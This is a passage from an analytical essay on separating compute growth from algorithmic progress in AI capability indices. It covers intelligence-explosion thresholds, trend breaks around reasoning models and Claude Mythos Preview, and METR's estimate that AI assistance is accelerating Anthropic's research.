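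A modest rise in k would noticeably affect the residual. Suppose k started at 0.168 and rose by 10% over the two and a half years of the index trend, while compute grew 5× a year. Measuring the new methods at the starting scale would then lower the residual from 5.3× to 4.5× a year. If k rose by 25%, the residual would fall to 3.5× a year.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise the index by about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, but this figure depends on the same assumption. If k rose by 25%, it would be about 0.23 at the starting scale.

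### Explaining the past and predicting at constant compute

An analyst explaining past progress can use either of Davidson's factors if the question is clear. The factor of 3.3 is how much more compute the company would have needed with its old methods, while the factor of 2.5 measures what the new methods would have achieved with the old compute budget. An account of what caused the improvement should report the joint part separately, or at least give both factors.

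A steady residual does not necessarily mean a steady stream of inventions. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent progress after 2017 came from using two ideas in increasingly large training runs.

A forecast of progress at constant compute should use the lower factor, 2.5× a year, because there is no joint part when training runs don't grow. The error from including the joint part compounds. Over five years, efficiency grows by a factor of about 410 at 3.3× a year and 98 at 2.5× a year.

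Forethought gives a historical version of this comparison, using figures from the first version of the MIT paper, which ran to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so a forecaster who doesn't expect another invention of that size should assume much slower progress.

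The question matters most in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems that do AI research keep accelerating progress without any additional computing hardware. Many models of this scenario depend on a parameter r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

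These growth rates are logarithmic, so using 2.5 instead of 3.3 in Davidson's example lowers r by 24%. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, which is enough to reverse the prediction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that efficiency progress is right at the threshold for such an explosion. An explosion occurred in 49% of the paper's simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

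### Measuring every few months

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods make an intelligence explosion less likely, but he thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training compute grows much less in a few months than in several years, so less of the measured progress can come from the combination of new methods and more compute.

If his example used four measurements a year, and compute and methods both improved evenly, compute would grow about 1.32× per quarter. In the first quarter, the new methods would save a factor of 1.28 at the new scale and 1.26 at the old one. Multiplying the four quarterly savings gives 2.7× a year at the new scales and 2.5× at the old ones, so r would be too high by only about 7%.

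More frequent measurement helps because each comparison uses recent methods as its reference. Once developers have adopted the transformer, both sides of every later comparison use it, and any further benefit from using it in larger runs counts as a gain from compute. Statistical offices similarly update the basket of goods every year and link the yearly results.

Davidson's conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and it doesn't apply to public estimates. Ho and colleagues used slopes from models released in 2023 and 2024 to interpret a frontier trend that extended to GPT-5. Companies can also test a method in small experiments for years before using it in a flagship model, and training runs may grow a great deal in the meantime. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to check this. The most useful figure would be the score of each new training recipe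 when run at the previous model's scale.

But if the compute behind the best models has grown slowly, the joint part is small no matter how rarely anyone measures. If the best models of 2026 were limited to 10^26 FLOP, compute would have grown 1.7× a year, and a 26% rise in the slope over one year would give a joint factor of only 1.15. With growth of 5× a year, the same rise would give 1.5. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

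### Whether small experiments are enough

Frequent measurement corrects the credit given to known methods, but it can't show whether developers would have found them without access to larger training runs.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI (Josephson, 2025), argues that algorithmic innovations often would not have produced their gains without growth in compute. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several innovations on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. From the literature, they estimated that the transformer reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large runs, and that innovations that need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. If researchers can recognize such innovations only in large experiments,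 a fixed supply of compute would slow their discovery as well as reduce their benefit.

The later MIT experiments cast doubt on Josephson's main example, the transformer. At around 10^15 FLOP, a tiny amount even in 2017, the transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM. A researcher with very little compute could have seen that it was better, though not how much better it would become. By Josephson's definition, an innovation that helps at small scale and more at large scale counts as compute-independent.

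Another of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. He says it had little benefit in the small models of 2019 and became valuable later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* replied that anyone could have predicted the later benefit from first principles.

Davidson had argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though only a few training runs worldwide were at the frontier. Josephson answers that a small experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. Ho also expects the shortage of compute to be a serious obstacle. He considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before he studied scale dependence, but he doesn't rule it out.

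Forethought points out that scale dependence could also justify a higher forecast. If each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, past discoveries are weak evidence of how many remain to be found at scales nobody has reached. Progress might then be slow if compute stopped growing at 10^27 FLOP per run, but fast if it stopped at 10^32, where researchers could use methods that bring no benefit today.

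## Attributing an acceleration to compute or to algorithms

The single trend of 0.55 index units a year masks an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues fitted two line segments instead of one, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the spring of 2024 and by 0.689 afterward. It is hard to tell from the residual whether compute or algorithms sped up, because a modest bend in the index changes the residual enormously.

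### How a bend changes the residual

At the average compute slope of 0.168, a rise of 0.352 units a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by 8 each year, and a rise of 0.689 units a year is equivalent to multiplying it by about 60. If the compute behind frontier models grew 5× a year throughout, the residual, which is the part that compute growth doesn't account for, rose from 1.6× to 12× a year.

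Effective compute doubled 3.0 times a year before the bend and 5.9 times a year afterward. Training compute accounted for 2.3 of those doublings in both periods, leaving 0.7 a year to attribute to better methods before the bend and 3.6 afterward. Methods therefore appear to have improved five times as fast after the bend, although the index rose only twice as fast.

Suppose that the index speeds up by a factor m, and that compute accounted for a share s of the logarithmic growth before the change. If compute growth and k stay the same, the growth rate of methods speeds up by a factor of:

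(m − s) / (1 − s)

Here m is 1.96 and s is 77%, which gives 5.1. If compute had accounted for only half the earlier growth, a doubled index slope would mean that methods improved three times as fast. Overestimating compute growth therefore makes the residual too low in both periods and exaggerates how much methods accelerated.

Compute growth or k may also have changed at the bend:

| Compute growth per year | Compute slope k | Residual before | Residual after |
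| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× throughout | 0.168 throughout | 1.6× | 12× |
| 5×, then 10× | 0.168 throughout | 1.6× | 6× |
| 5×, then 37× | 0.168 throughout | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| 1.55× throughout | 0.168 throughout | 5.2× | 39× |
| 5× throughout | 0.168, then 0.21 | 1.6× | 5.3× |
| 5× throughout | 0.168, then 0.33 | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| 5× throughout | 0.168, then 0.12 | 1.6× | 62× |

Compute alone is very unlikely to explain the bend, because its growth would have had to rise to 37× a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 months of growth at that pace would give 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it lists.

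The row with 1.55× compute growth is probably closest to the truth for most record-setting models of the period. Compute growth of 5× would imply that methods hardly improved in 2023 and early 2024, which is odd because phi-3-mini matched Llama 2-70B during that time with a fraction of its training compute. With growth of 1.55×, methods improved quickly in both periods, and the rate of improvement rose by a factor of 2.2.

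A change in k is harder to rule out without suitable families of reasoning models. If reasoning training made extra compute more useful, k rose at about the time of the bend. A 25% rise in k would cut the later residual from 12× to 5.3×.

### Evidence for the bend of 2024

Epoch AI found a similar bend in its own index. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had the highest score at some point. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two lines that met at that date. The best fit put the break on April 8, 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3× to 3.1×.

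Seventeen data points are not many for establishing that a break occurred, let alone for dating it. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting accelerations and found a false-alarm rate of 38%. Even if such a method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. Epoch AI's comparison of one line with two gives a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of two, which is stronger but still moderate evidence. When Epoch resampled the frontier data 2,000 times, the two-line model scored better in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalized the extra parameters.

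Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the 90% interval for the break ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first of them. This is probably because the fit requires the lines before and after the break to meet. Without a jump, the fitted trend has to steepen earlier to reach the same later scores. In a later analysis with data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning ones. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher on the day the first reasoning models came out. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backward.

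At 4 ECI points per factor of e in compute, the jump was a one-time gain equivalent to about 3 times the compute. The steeper slope is equivalent to an additional factor of 7 every year, so it soon matters much more than the jump. Dividing by compute growth of 5× gives a residual of 6.6× for the reasoning line but only 0.9× for the non-reasoning line. A residual below 1 would mean that methods had got worse, which is another sign that 5× is too high for the earlier record-setting models.

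Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the shape of the trend more thoroughly by comparing eight candidates, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models.

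Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well as two straight lines. If compute growth is steady, two straight lines imply that the residual stepped up once and has been constant since, while an exponential curve implies that it is still rising.

A fourth measure, built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not targeted these conditions in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the jump in the residual may be much smaller for other skills.

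### Claude Mythos Preview

A break near the end of the data is much harder to interpret. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, showed the AECI trend bending upward, but the size of the bend depended on where Anthropic placed the break. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

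Converting these slopes requires a compute slope, k, in AECI points per factor of e in compute. Based on seven models with published scores on both scales, one unit of Ho and colleagues' index equals about 29 AECI points, so k is about 4.8. The conversion is rough, especially because the April chart used the wrong anchor model. With compute growth of 5× a year, the residual before the break is about 5× a year. Afterward it is 81× a year with a break at Opus 4.5 and 250,000× with a break at Opus 4.6. The 250,000× figure is not a plausible rate of improvement in methods. The later break leaves only two months of data, so one unusually good model determines the slope.

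Comparing the two models directly is more sensible. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. That eight-point AECI difference is equivalent to 5.3 times the compute. At the earlier pace, effective compute would have grown 1.7-fold in two months, so only a factor of about 3 is left to explain.

A larger training run could supply it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes the model's roughly fivefold price as evidence that it was about five times as large. If so, its training compute depends on how much text Anthropic used:

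| Training compute relative to Opus 4.6 | Gain expected from compute | Left for methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 0 points | 5.3× |
| 5× (five times the parameters, same amount of text) | 7.7 points | 1.1× |
| 25× (five times the parameters and five times the text) | 15.5 points | 0.2× |

The middle row accounts for nearly the whole jump. In the last row, compute should have raised the score by almost twice as much as it did, so either the compute slope is lower at this level or the run was smaller than assumed. Price is weak evidence of size, especially for a model with no close competitor.

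Anthropic said that research by people, not AI assistance, accounted for the gains it could identify. It had interviewed the staff involved but withheld the details as sensitive. If better methods produced much of the jump, the residual did rise, but the rise is little evidence that AI is speeding up research. Better methods and more compute could both have contributed, since a developer can use new methods in a larger run.

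Opus 4.7 gives some support to the view that model size caused the jump. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored close to the old trend. If a general improvement in methods had caused the jump, a smaller model released at about the same time should have benefited too, unless Anthropic had settled that model's design earlier.

The third possibility was that AI tools were already making Anthropic's researchers much faster. In an informal poll, 130 technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2×, because research also needs compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions even the fourfold figure, if it means that the help is worth as much as having every employee do everything, including thinking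 and meetings, four times as fast. Even if the poll was accurate, staff could not have used Mythos Preview to develop most of the methods that went into it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for an acceleration with half a year more data and access to Anthropic's internal records. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff reviewed benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

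A published commentary, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives METR's recent trend as 29 AECI points a year. The earlier pace was therefore about 15.3. The next table converts different estimates of the speed-up into residuals, assuming k of 4.8 and compute growth of 5× a year in both periods:

| Speed-up of the index | Basis | Residual per year | Speed-up of methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
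| None | Earlier trend | 5× | None |
| 1.4× | All developers' models included | 17× | 1.8× |
| 1.5× | Low end of the interval | 24× | 2.0× |
| 1.63× | One-time jump for Mythos | 36× | 2.3× |
| 1.9× | METR's main estimate | 85× | 2.8× |
| 2.8× | High end of the interval | 1,500× | 4.6× |

The residuals rely on a slope measured on old Llama models, which scored far lower, so the last column is safer to quote. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of capability growth through better methods would require methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The formula above gives the same range if compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that its training compute grew more slowly than 5× a year. If it grew 1.7× a year,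 methods sped up by only 2.1×.

Faster growth in training compute is unlikely to explain the acceleration. That growth would have had to rise from 5× to almost 90× a year to produce all of it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which saw the internal figures, is confident that training compute isn't the explanation. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

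Outsiders can't check the estimate of 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain.

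The benchmark estimate, which is easier to examine, ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the data. When dprkay separated the Mythos class from the smaller Opus models on METR's chart, a one-time jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. In the public ECI data, Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period instead ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, which leaves out the larger class, the rate is 18 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. A larger class of model thus explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, but probably not all of it.

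### One company or the whole frontier

Including other developers' models lowers METR's estimate of the speed-up from 1.9× to 1.4×. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

The industry's frontier has not clearly accelerated a second time. Between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the highest ECI score rose by 18 points a year, compared with 13 over the preceding year. But no model beat Fable 5 before the data ended on September 1, and counting those twelve weeks lowers the recent rate to 13.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in September, almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line of 14 points a year.

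Time horizons imply about the same pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. This corresponds to 15 ECI points a year under the relation that Ho and colleagues fitted to earlier models.

nostalgebraist, who suspects that reasoning training caused both OpenAI's and Anthropic's accelerations, uses this pattern to question METR's explanation. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again in late 2025, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did originally. Instead, each company sped up only once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because they weren't yet good enough, and Anthropic's might simply be the same gain arriving a year late.

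That would still raise Anthropic's residual, but the increase would come from catching up with a known technique. However, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break, so the explanation holds only if Anthropic scaled up its reinforcement learning well after it first used it for reasoning. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show whether it did.

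The frontier can also bend when no developer speeds up. If one company improves faster than the leader and overtakes it, the highest score starts to follow that company's steeper trend. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue, where OpenAI had been growing 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic about 10×. Their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company's own rate changes. An analyst should check each company's trend separately before calling a bend in the frontier an acceleration in methods.

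### AI researchers or research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but developers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this compute deserves much of the credit METR gives to AI. His reasoning starts from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress in methods depends on research labor L and experiment compute E:

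pace of progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they produce more ideas than the existing chips can test, which gives Anthropic a strong incentive to increase experiment compute too. If AI multiplies effective labor by K and Anthropic also multiplies experiment compute by K, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% of the total acceleration in these proportions attributes 44% of the total to AI and 36% to research compute.

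The result depends on how much Anthropic increased its experiment compute. If it raised compute only by the square root of K, AI's share would be 57%. For the share to fall below half, the logarithmic increase in compute would have to be about three-quarters as large as the increase in labor. Only an increase beyond the earlier trend counts, because the usual growth in experiment compute was already producing the usual rate of progress.

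Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives rather than from evidence of what it did. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic also needs them for training and serving customers, so shifting more of them to research may require steeply increasing sacrifices in those other uses. Still, he has identified a gap in the public case for the 80% figure.

Estimates of how much AI has raised researchers' productivity also depend on the amount of experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, if methods are improving 2.8 times as fast and experiment compute stayed on its old trend, labor must be 6.5 times as productive. If compute rose in step with labor, 2.8 times is enough. Cotra, who gives labor and compute equal weight, estimates 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. In April, however,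 Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift reported in its poll.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then removing the AI tools would eventually remove both gains, so crediting AI with the full 80% is reasonable. But if a government limited research compute and left the tools alone, Anthropic would lose the part of the gain that depends on compute. Tadepalli draws this conclusion too, and considers it a reason to favor rules that restrict R&D compute. The dispute doesn't affect the capability accounts, because AI labor and experiment compute both end up in the residual.

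### When loss accelerates and the index does not

METR's researchers found a sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, but the ECI did not accelerate with it. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 166 in September 2026, a rate of 14 or 15 points a year, which is close to the pace over the whole reasoning era.

An analyst would therefore date OpenAI's acceleration to 2026 using loss, but to 2024 using the index. Both dates are correct, because loss doesn't capture gains from post-training.

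The split between compute and algorithms can therefore change even while the index rises linearly. At 14 ECI points a year, effective compute grows about 33× a year. If OpenAI achieved its lower loss by increasing training compute 20× in a year, the residual fell to 1.7×. If it used better pretraining methods while compute grew 5×, the residual stayed at 6.6×, and gains from later training must have slowed for the total to remain at 33×. OpenAI's loss curve is compatible with either account unless the training compute of each model is known.
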